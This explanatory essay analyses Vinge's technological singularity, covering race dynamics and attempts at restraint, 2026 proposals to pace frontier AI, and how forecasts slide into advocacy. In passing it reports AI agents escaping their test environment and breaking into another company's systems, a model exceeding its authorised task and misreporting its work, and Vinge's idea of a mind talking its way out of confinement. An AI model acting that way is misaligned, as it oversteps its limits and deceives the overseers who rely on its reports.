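| Customs and institutions | Whether countries still hold elections | Mostly not |

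Trend forecasts fail after a singularity because the trends reflect what human engineers achieved. Yudkowsky points out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts both Vinge's strong claim and the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would no longer run at a human pace.

Whether elections would survive is harder to classify because it depends on what the new minds want. Elections might well continue if those minds wanted people to go on governing themselves, but nothing in economics or physics would protect elections if the minds were indifferent. Knowing what the first superhuman minds will want would therefore improve forecasts of human life more than knowing how intelligent they will be.

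## Whether a singularity could be prevented or slowed

Vinge thought attempts to delay building superhuman minds would fail, though delay is the obvious precaution if nobody knows what the first ones will want. He wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and that progress would continue even if every government was in deadly fear of the result. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that anyone who forbids it only lets somebody else get it first.

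Vinge's only example of a ban was the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines that imitate the human mind. He didn't test his argument on real bans or explain under what conditions competition defeats them.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries can each race to build superhuman AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth G and the other loses G. If both race, neither gets ahead. Whether one or both race, each country also faces an expected loss of D from the risk of disaster, such as losing control of the AI, because one uncontrolled superhuman mind could harm everyone.

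If neither country races, both score 0. If one races alone, it scores G − D and the other scores −G − D. If both race, each scores −D.

| Case | G | D | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's argument | 5 | 2 | 3 | −7 | −2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Small advantage | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | Do what the other does |
| Strong fear | 5 | 6 | −1 | −11 | −6 | Do what the other does |
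| Good verification | 5 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | Do what the other does |

In the top row, a country scores 3 rather than 0 by racing if the other holds back, and −2 rather than −7 if the other races. Both therefore race and score −2, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to American AI companies, none of which can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

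Vinge's conclusion depends on three premises: the leader gains a lot, nobody can verify that a rival is holding back, and fear of disaster is weaker than the desire to win. If any one of them is false, each country's best choice is to match what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which either mutual restraint or a race can last.

The verification row uses an assumed 80% chance that a country racing in secret is detected early enough for its rival to catch up. This cuts the country's expected advantage from 5 to 1. Cheating would bring an expected loss at any detection chance above 60%, so inspections needn't be perfect.

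Fear is less reliable, because a country that holds back alone still gets the worst score. In the fear row, a country does better on average by holding back only if the chance that the other country also holds back is above G/D, which is 83%. If D were 60 instead of 6, a chance of just over 8% would be enough. So Vinge could be right that frightened governments would race anyway, but only if they distrusted each other deeply or were less frightened than he supposed.

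Restraint is harder with more developers. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superhuman AI on widely available hardware, which would make cheating harder to detect.

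A ban with even a 2% chance of failing each year would probably fail within 35 years. Slowing a singularity is therefore a much more realistic aim than preventing one permanently. Vinge's argument doesn't separate the two, though a thirty-year delay would matter a great deal to people alive now.

The advantage may also grow as AI speeds up its own improvement because, as Ord points out, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead of a rival has a system 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the system eight times as capable as the rival's. A speed limit that applied to everyone would shrink this gap and weaken the incentive to race.

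### Three attempts at restraint

Human germline editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no country rushed to allow the practice.

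Restraint on editing human embryos has held mainly because the advantage is so small. An edited child takes about twenty years to grow up, and most couples at risk of passing on a serious inherited disease can screen their embryos instead. This case is a poor guide to AI, because AI companies can earn money from a new model within weeks. But biological enhancement is one of Vinge's routes to a greater mind, and people have restrained it while leaving the others open.

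Biological weapons are a closer match. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, partly because germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. A treaty banned them in 1972 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Russia's president admitted the cause only in 1992.

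The United States stopped developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union carried on, as Vinge would have predicted. Stopping did the United States little harm, because the Soviet lead gave little advantage. A secret lead in superhuman AI might matter far more. But training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to spot than a laboratory growing bacteria. A finished model is harder to control than training, because anyone who steals the file can copy it.

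Nuclear weapons offered a very large advantage, and nobody prevented their invention. The United States began its project because it feared Germany would get the bomb first, although Germany never came close. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later.

Restraint did much better at limiting the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and now has about 12,000. Fear of the bomb was intense, and cheating was hard to hide because enriching uranium takes large plants and underground tests shake the ground. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise.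 The temptation to carry on is also probably greater with AI, because bombs have no paying customers and don't help anyone design better bombs.

### Fear and verification in 2026

Many people who build AI now share the fear. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had already paused some of its work on advanced models after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

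In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first-day signers included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

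The signatories therefore accept much of Vinge's description of the present, but they treat the lack of verification as a solvable problem. Their signatures are weak evidence of strong fear, because they gave up little by signing. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they are asking for preparation, not for any change of pace now.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and called it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In the game above, it would raise the chance of catching a cheat, but only in countries that let the evaluators in.

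In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. This would set a legal minimum for the time between model generations. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

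In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how much these measures would delay AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because other research would continue during the delay.

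Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and a company that slows down alone may lose that much of its lead while causing almost no delay, as Vinge's argument implies. Anthropic still slowed down, so competition evidently leaves a company some room for caution.

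OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is similar evidence. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and reported what it had done. Vinge had expected competition to favour less restricted machines, because he thought strict safety rules would make a machine less capable. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as a safety reason. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. And a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for research.

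### What governments could change

A government can resolve the dilemma for companies in its country by imposing the same limit on all of them, but countries have no equivalent way out. The US government has already held models back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable.

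President Trump has mostly chosen not to use this power. In September six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, with a vague reference to future laws. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He has also written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he believes that winning brings such a large advantage and that the danger is manageable without strict rules, his situation matches the game in the table's top row.

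It is less clear that China is playing the same game. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is racing to superintelligence, and they do not yet see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. This is weak evidence, since a secret race might look much the same from outside. But if they are right, the greatest danger may be that one country wrongly believes its rival will race. In an assurance game, a country that believes this will race too, much as the United States did when it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

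Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing the race.

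Both accept that competition limits what one country can do, so their disagreement depends largely on how long it takes to make superhuman AI safe. Neither approach can make much progress without some trust between the US and Chinese governments. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start.

### Choosing how it begins

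Vinge also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman mind, because one that thought a million times faster than its keepers could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Even if people can't stop the singularity, he thought their early actions might make it less harmful, much as a small push at the start might change an avalanche's path.

In the game, two countries or companies that insist on racing can therefore still make D smaller. Amodei describes one way to do this. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice, so competition rewards caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to go faster, and that even its best practices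 are far from adequate. The recruiting effect helps only if it lowers the danger by more than the extra speed adds to it.

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would offer a safer start than pure AI, because people would take part in the change. Besides human–computer teams, he suggested direct links to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise use a computer only by picking from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes with great precision.

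By the end of the essay, Vinge was sure only that projects to amplify human intelligence deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

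The competition argument also applies to amplification, since a country with enhanced scientists would have an advantage over one without them. AI is also much further along than brain implants, which could probably catch up only if AI slowed for a long time. Human–computer teams already exist, and one of them, Levent Alpöge and Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. But Claude is one of the AI systems whose progress Amodei wants to slow.

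## Predicting a singularity and arguing for one

Whether people should slow a singularity down depends partly on whether they want one, and a forecast can't tell them that. Writers on the subject still tend to slide from predicting a singularity to recommending it. They often run four claims together:

- **Forecast**: a singularity will happen.
- **Conditional forecast**: a singularity will happen if something else does, for instance if computers keep getting cheaper.
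- **Verdict**: a singularity would be good.
- **Call to action**: people should hasten it.

Both kinds of forecast are descriptive claims, so evidence about machines, growth and history can directly support or undermine them. Verdicts and calls to action are advocacy claims, which usually need the same evidence but also need a premise about what is worth having.

### The missing premise

Suppose someone proved that superhuman machines will appear by 2030 and that humanity will die out soon afterwards. It wouldn't logically follow that this is bad without the further premise that human extinction is bad. Almost everyone would add that premise without noticing, but Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, did not add it in the 1998 discussion. Like Vinge, he guessed that the singularity would come between 2005 and 2030, but he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not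 to humanity: "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." Vinge also thought that a singularity might destroy humanity, and called this unfortunate.

The two men made nearly the same forecast but disagreed about whether its worst outcome would be a loss. No fact about computers could show that either had made a mistake in logic. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how.

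A conditional forecast also needs a value judgment before it can justify acting. "If we build superhuman AI, it will cure cancer" is a reason to build it only if the cure is worth the risks. Writers leave such judgments out because most readers share them, and for curing cancer this does no harm. The omission matters more when the forecast includes things people disagree about, such as living forever or being replaced by machines.

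An argument for hastening a singularity because it would be good also needs a premise about timing. Suppose a singularity has a 50% chance of going well if it comes now and a 90% chance if it comes in ten years. Someone who thinks a good singularity would be the best event in history then has a strong reason to wait. Someone else might want to hasten a singularity without thinking it good, because the alternative looks worse. One argument for speed in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) is that somebody will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

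People also make the reverse mistake, inferring that a singularity will happen from the belief that it should. The novelist David Brin wrote in 1998 that he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". His reasoning was that weapons of mass destruction were spreading and only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. That may be a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

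### Nobody campaigns for an eclipse

If a singularity is certain to happen whatever people do, nobody has a reason to help it happen. The benefit of promoting an event is roughly

(chance with your help − chance without it) × value of the event

If an event has a 100% chance of happening with or without people's help, their help has no benefit, however wonderful the event would be. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler raised this objection in 1896 against Marxists, who said socialism was inevitable but founded parties to bring it about. He compared this to founding a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

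The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human effort causes revolutions, unlike eclipses. Something can be inevitable because enough people are sure to work for it. Vinge's argument from competition likewise expects a singularity because somebody would always want the advantage of getting there first.

This reply justifies the movement's work better than it justifies any single member's. If others would do the work anyway, one more programmer or investor changes only when the singularity comes and on what terms. Even so, bringing a cure for cancer forward by a year would save about ten million lives, and a small change in how carefully people build the first superhuman mind could matter more than any change in timing. But someone who calls a singularity inevitable has to argue for hastening it on the grounds of timing and terms, not the size of its benefits, because on this view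 people will get those benefits either way.

Yudkowsky saw part of the difficulty by 2000. He wrote that if something will happen whatever people do, "that's destiny". He considered the singularity a natural event rather than destiny, which was why he and others were trying to make it happen.

Arguing that something is both good and inevitable works much better as persuasion than as logic. People who think it is good have a reason to join, and if they also think it is inevitable, they expect to be on the winning side and see resistance as pointless. Vinge noticed this in 1998 when he read Yudkowsky's contribution, which argued that the singularity was both good and close to unavoidable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with it, which he took as a reason to be careful. He warned that pairing a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time" had driven many of the most successful ideologies,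 whether or not their claims were true, but he added that "sometimes the combo assertion is true!"

Vinge advised comparing events as they unfold with the scenarios. This can test the claim that a singularity is inevitable, but it can't show that the result is good unless observers already have some idea of what good would be.

### Four texts, claim by claim

In his 1993 essay, Vinge mainly forecast the singularity and never decided whether it would be good or bad. He wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable regarding these events "from one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". He feared extinction, but thought there might be scarier outcomes. Superhuman minds might keep human-like ones as components, some doing nothing but signal processing, others so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. The best outcome he could hope for was that humans would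 become their own successors, treat those who stayed behind kindly, and live as long as the universe allows.

Even that hope worried him, because a mind that never grew would eventually resemble "a repeating tape loop", and one that did grow might lose all fellow-feeling for the person it had been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil, although he saw a hint of a usable ethics in a rule he credited to I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The essay comes closest to advocacy in its list of intelligence amplification projects, which Vinge said would "advance us toward the Singularity", though he was recommending that route more than he was urging speed.

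In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky made all four claims with hardly any doubt. He answered "Is the Singularity a good thing?" with "Yes", and said that only extinction could prevent it. He had a goal for its timing as well as a guess. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", and he explained that "that's not a prediction; that's a target date." When 2005 passed without a singularity, he had missed his target, but his prediction had not yet failed because his guess ran to 2030.

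Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses his charts of exponential progress to predict a singularity around 2045. Kurzweil also argues for one, though with safeguards. He describes the coming period as neither utopian nor dystopian, but he treats disease and death as problems to overcome, and he argues that broad bans on dangerous technologies would deprive people of the benefits and drive the work underground.

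Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) opens with the claim that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems in 2026 that could "figure out novel insights", and that year's results in mathematics bear him out. He is more careful about whether the change will be good. He writes that the future "can be vastly better than the present", and suggests that the best path is to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

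| Text | Will it happen? | Would it be good? | Should people hasten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, if it is possible at all, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Perhaps wonderful, perhaps worse than extinction | He makes no general call for speed, but wants a less harmful start |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Yes, unless humanity destroys itself first | Yes, even if humanity doesn't survive it | Yes, by 2005 if possible |
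| Kurzweil, 2005 | Yes, around 2045, if the trends in computing continue | On balance yes, with serious dangers | Yes, with safeguards and without broad bans |
| Altman, 2025 | It has already begun | It can be, if people solve alignment and share access | He doesn't say so outright, but his company is building it |

Altman's two conditions apply to his judgment that the takeoff will be good, not to his forecast. On his account, it has started whether or not anyone solves alignment. Fortune (2025) reported that social media users hotly debated his assertion that AI had begun to improve itself, and that new research suggested he might be right. Settling that question would not tell readers whether the takeoff is good. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Altman's optimism, the weaker point, objecting that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would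 be fine when the default was that it would not be.

Unlike Vinge, Altman can also act on his forecast. He describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, so when he predicts superintelligence he is partly announcing a plan. This makes him better informed than most forecasters, and gives him more reason to want people to believe him.

### How "singularitarian" changed its meaning

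Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement (technological optimists who wanted to overcome human limits), coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. It meant someone who believed in the concept of a singularity, so it would have applied to Vinge no matter how much he dreaded one.

Yudkowsky deliberately redefined "singularitarian" to mean "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so believing that a Singularity is possible or even probable is no longer enough. He compared the word to "libertarian". Just as a libertarian wants liberty for everybody, a singularitarian wants a Singularity for everybody, so a person who hopes to be the first to copy their mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind is not a singularitarian.

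He accepted almost any motive for being a singularitarian, including selfishness, altruism and curiosity. A singularitarian could even believe that a singularity would exterminate humanity, provided they were willing to share that fate. But he also listed a principle against suppressing technology, arguing that bans spread from one technology to the next and leave dangerous work to rogue states and terrorists. People usually joined for more optimistic reasons. The *Singularitarian FAQ* says that nobody is really sure what life after a singularity would be like, then describes an end to pain and suffering and a world about as close to utopia as possible.

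In 2005 Kurzweil moved the word partway back towards its earlier meaning. He defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which takes more than belief but requires no action. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013), people had by then begun to use the word without Yudkowsky's principles. A sentence such as "singularitarians expect superhuman AI by 2045" can therefore describe a forecast, a political programme or a private outlook, depending on who wrote it.

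### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's early writing gives the clearest example of advocacy resting on one hidden premise, that life after a singularity is worth hurrying towards. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) used *Sites* to announce a web page that explained "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity" and also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" If life after a singularity is unknowable, nobody can know whether that premise is true.

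By 1997 he had an argument that was meant to get around this. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed it, with evident pain. In outline it went as follows:

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, every choice is as good as every other, so this possibility can't count against any choice and people can ignore it.
3. If some are, people have failed for 2,500 years to work out which, so they need a superintelligence to find out.
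4. Therefore people should build one.

The second step is sound, because adding the same number to the value of every option never changes which is best. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a machine that discovers what is right might not care about doing it. The young Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. Someone had raised Hume's point with him, that an "ought" can come only from another "ought". He replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing could exist, since real things come only from other real things. He counted morality among the problems that only a superintelligence could solve.

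Bostrom identified the gap in December 1998, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) answered almost line by line. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked. A superintelligence might know good from bad and have no motive to act on that knowledge, so its builders should give it strong moral drives and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky replied that imposing values on such a mind was exactly the wrong answer, because any mistake in them might grow. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and warned that people who tried to slow it down might be run over.

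Bostrom won that argument after a few years. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), the institute's goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target date and explained why 2005 would be better. Yudkowsky then looked into the alignment problem, decided that he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality, and moved the institute to work on alignment around 2003.

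Twenty years later the institute gave up hope that researchers would solve the problem in time. Since 2023 its main aim has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky wrote "Shut it all down" in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *TIME*.

Yudkowsky kept much of the old forecast. He still thinks that people can build superhuman machines, perhaps soon, and that such machines would transform everything. He also still wants a good singularity. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. He mainly changed his mind about one factual premise, what a superintelligence would want, and that was enough to move him from wanting to build one "as fast as possible" to wanting to stop.

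He also replaced a plain forecast with a conditional one. In 1998 he wrote that the singularity "will happen to us", but the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025 is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Calling for a halt makes sense only if people can choose not to build superintelligence, so he had to give up the belief that it was unstoppable, as well as the belief that it would be moral. The conditional forecast also explains why, as The Decoder reports, he has no patience with attempts to tie policy to forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive. He is sure that building it would be fatal whenever it happened, so he doesn't need to know the date.

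### Effective accelerationism

The best-known advocates of faster technological progress today call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to a May 2022 tweet by a user calling himself Beff Jezos. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Many of his readers were perplexed, and some asked what e/acc was.

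Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, offered an explanation that starts from physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy, as the Earth's surface is by sunlight, tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release more of that energy. On this view life is one product of the tendency, and markets and machines carry it further. The founders conclude that people should go along with it. Studio Dirt quotes their aim as "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", so that new forms of consciousness can flourish. ("Technocapital" means technology and capital markets driving each other's growth.)

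Even if England's theory is right, it can't support the conclusion. If the universe tends to produce things that capture more energy, it will do so without a movement to encourage it. The tendency also doesn't show which of those things are worth having. A forest fire releases stored energy much faster than the forest did, but that doesn't mean people should start fires. Mother Jones calls this part of the doctrine the "thermodynamic will of the universe", but physics describes the behavior of matter, which has no will.

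Accelerationists do have a value premise, which is that more consciousness and more flourishing would be good. Many people could accept that. The case then depends on whether speed makes flourishing more likely, and accelerationists have arguments for this that don't rely on thermodynamics. New technology has made most people far richer and healthier than their ancestors. Regulators can stop useful things as easily as harmful ones, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow would concentrate power in a few hands. These points are reasonable, but they are based on technologies whose failures left people alive to learn from them. The dispute is about whether the failures of superhuman AI would too.

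Some advocates also have money at stake. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed dozens of AI companies, argues that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", Mother Jones reports. Beff Jezos went further and called giving to charity a waste compared with investing in start-ups. A critic quoted by Studio Dirt called inevitability "a really key aspect" of this thinking, but said it poorly describes how technology has developed. That makes e/acc a recent case of the pairing Vinge warned about.

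### The cost of waiting

The most serious argument for speed is that people are dying in the meantime. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that 150,000 people died every day, and that he wanted his four grandparents, who were all still alive, to stay alive. Today about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If a good singularity would end disease and ageing, each year of delay allows up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, in addition to poverty and pain.

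This is only 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. If a failed singularity would kill everyone, a year's delay saves more of those people than die during it if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Ten years would have to lower it by about 7.5 points. So the argument against delay is strong only if the danger is tiny or waiting does little or nothing to reduce it. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would gain from more caution, and the chance of a war or another disaster during the wait, which favours speed.

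Yudkowsky and Soares reply more bluntly that hurrying to build superintelligence would not save the dying, because it "kills exactly the same people". They would instead use specialised AI to speed up medical research, and preserve the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them. The first suggestion is sensible, but the second is also a gamble, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

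Their reply also assumes that superhuman AI would almost certainly be fatal. Lawfare calls this central thesis unproven and lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These are fair doubts about near-certain doom, but they weaken the case for caution much less. A reader who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a few years of work could halve it, has reason to wait even without accepting a claim as strong as the book's title.

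Counting lives leaves out whether people can reverse the outcome. They can end a delay whenever they decide it has gone on too long, but if they lose control of a superhuman mind with the wrong goals, they probably can't regain it. The deaths during a delay are irreversible too, but the survivors can still correct the policy. But a delay might become permanent through habit or politics, which would be a loss even by the standards of those now calling for a halt.

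The lack of consent would count against taking the risk even if the odds were good. Yudkowsky's article for *TIME* mentions the children "who did not choose this", and he and Soares observe that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. An accelerationist can answer that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to a delay either. But a patient who takes an experimental drug risks mainly their own life, while a company that builds a dangerous superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to the experiment and may not know about it. Unanimous consent is impossible for any large decision, so in practice this is an argument for leaving the decision to elected governments rather than companies.

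### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast can influence the event it describes. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

Suppose that superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 if investors expect it to take longer, and a 50% chance if they think it is close and spend accordingly. An influential forecaster could publish either number and be right, as long as people believe it. A forecaster who deliberately chooses between them does so based on which future they prefer, which makes the forecast a form of advocacy.

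Moore's law worked partly in this way. From the early 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers used the trend as a target in shared, published roadmaps, so that each firm could have its part ready when the others did. But believing in a goal doesn't always make it achievable. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain started rival programmes the next year for fear of falling behind, but none of the three produced such a machine.

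Warnings about AI can encourage people to build it, just as promises can. A warning that a machine could take over the world implies that the machine would be very powerful, and some listeners will remember only that. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) describes Yudkowsky as one of the key figures behind the AI industry's ideas, although he wants to close much of the industry down. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of general AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

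In a race to build superhuman intelligence, the belief that the winner takes everything matters more than whether it is true. Vinge imagined two countries that are each convinced, rightly or wrongly, that final victory goes to whoever gets there first. They spy on each other with ever better technology until the last hours of the race, when both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". The same reasoning appeared in readers' discussion of Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a post about his change of mind. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, doubted that anyone who solved safety first would also be the first to build a powerful AI. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in getting there faster unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

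Heavy spending on AI is weak evidence that a singularity is near, because the spending partly reflects forecasts of one. If investors rely on laboratories' predictions, and laboratories cite the investment as a sign of confidence, both are relying on the same opinion. The forecasts could still be correct.

### Religion in disguise

Critics have long said that the singularity is a religious idea presented as a scientific one. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that it was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". In his introduction to the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to the belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

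Singularity predictions do resemble religious prophecy in promising that the present world will soon end, that beings far above humans will decide what follows, and that people may escape death. Yudkowsky called the last stage of a singularity the "Techno-Rapture" in 1998, and Vinge closed his 1993 essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension. Both men recognized the resemblance. Yudkowsky asked singularitarians with religious motives to mention them at most once and then keep quiet, to keep the idea free of religion. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs".

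All this may explain why people believe in a singularity, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A man may take a blood pressure drug because he is terrified of dying, but it still takes a clinical trial to find out whether the drug works. Similarly, finding out whether AI research can speed itself up requires measuring quantities such as the returns ratio, which don't depend on what the researcher hopes for.

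The charge of wishful thinking somewhat weakens arguments from authority. If people would believe in a singularity anyway because they long for it, the number of clever people who believe in it is weak evidence that it will happen. The charge also gives believers a reason to check their own reasoning more carefully. Yudkowsky admits that in 1997 he was skilled at refuting other people's arguments and would have found the flaw in his own if he had wanted to.

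Critics now apply the charge to fear as well as hope. Watkins accuses Yudkowsky of confusing an ordinary human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". But if longing explains why some people expect paradise and dread explains why others expect extinction, the explanation fits any belief about superhuman AI and can't help anyone choose between them. A better test is whether believers accept that anything could prove them wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, and readers can soon check that prediction. A believer who kept moving the date without losing confidence would deserve the comparison with failed prophets.

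### Questions to ask of a new text

Anyone who reads a new essay, speech or manifesto about the singularity can sort its claims by asking:

- Does the author say that it will happen, or that it will happen if something else does? If the second, how likely is the condition?
- What would show that the forecast was wrong, and by when?
- Where does the author say that the result would be good, and good for whom?
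- If the author wants it sooner, is the comparison with having it later or with never having it?
- If the author calls it inevitable, what does that leave for the reader to change?
- What does the author gain if people believe the forecast and act on it?

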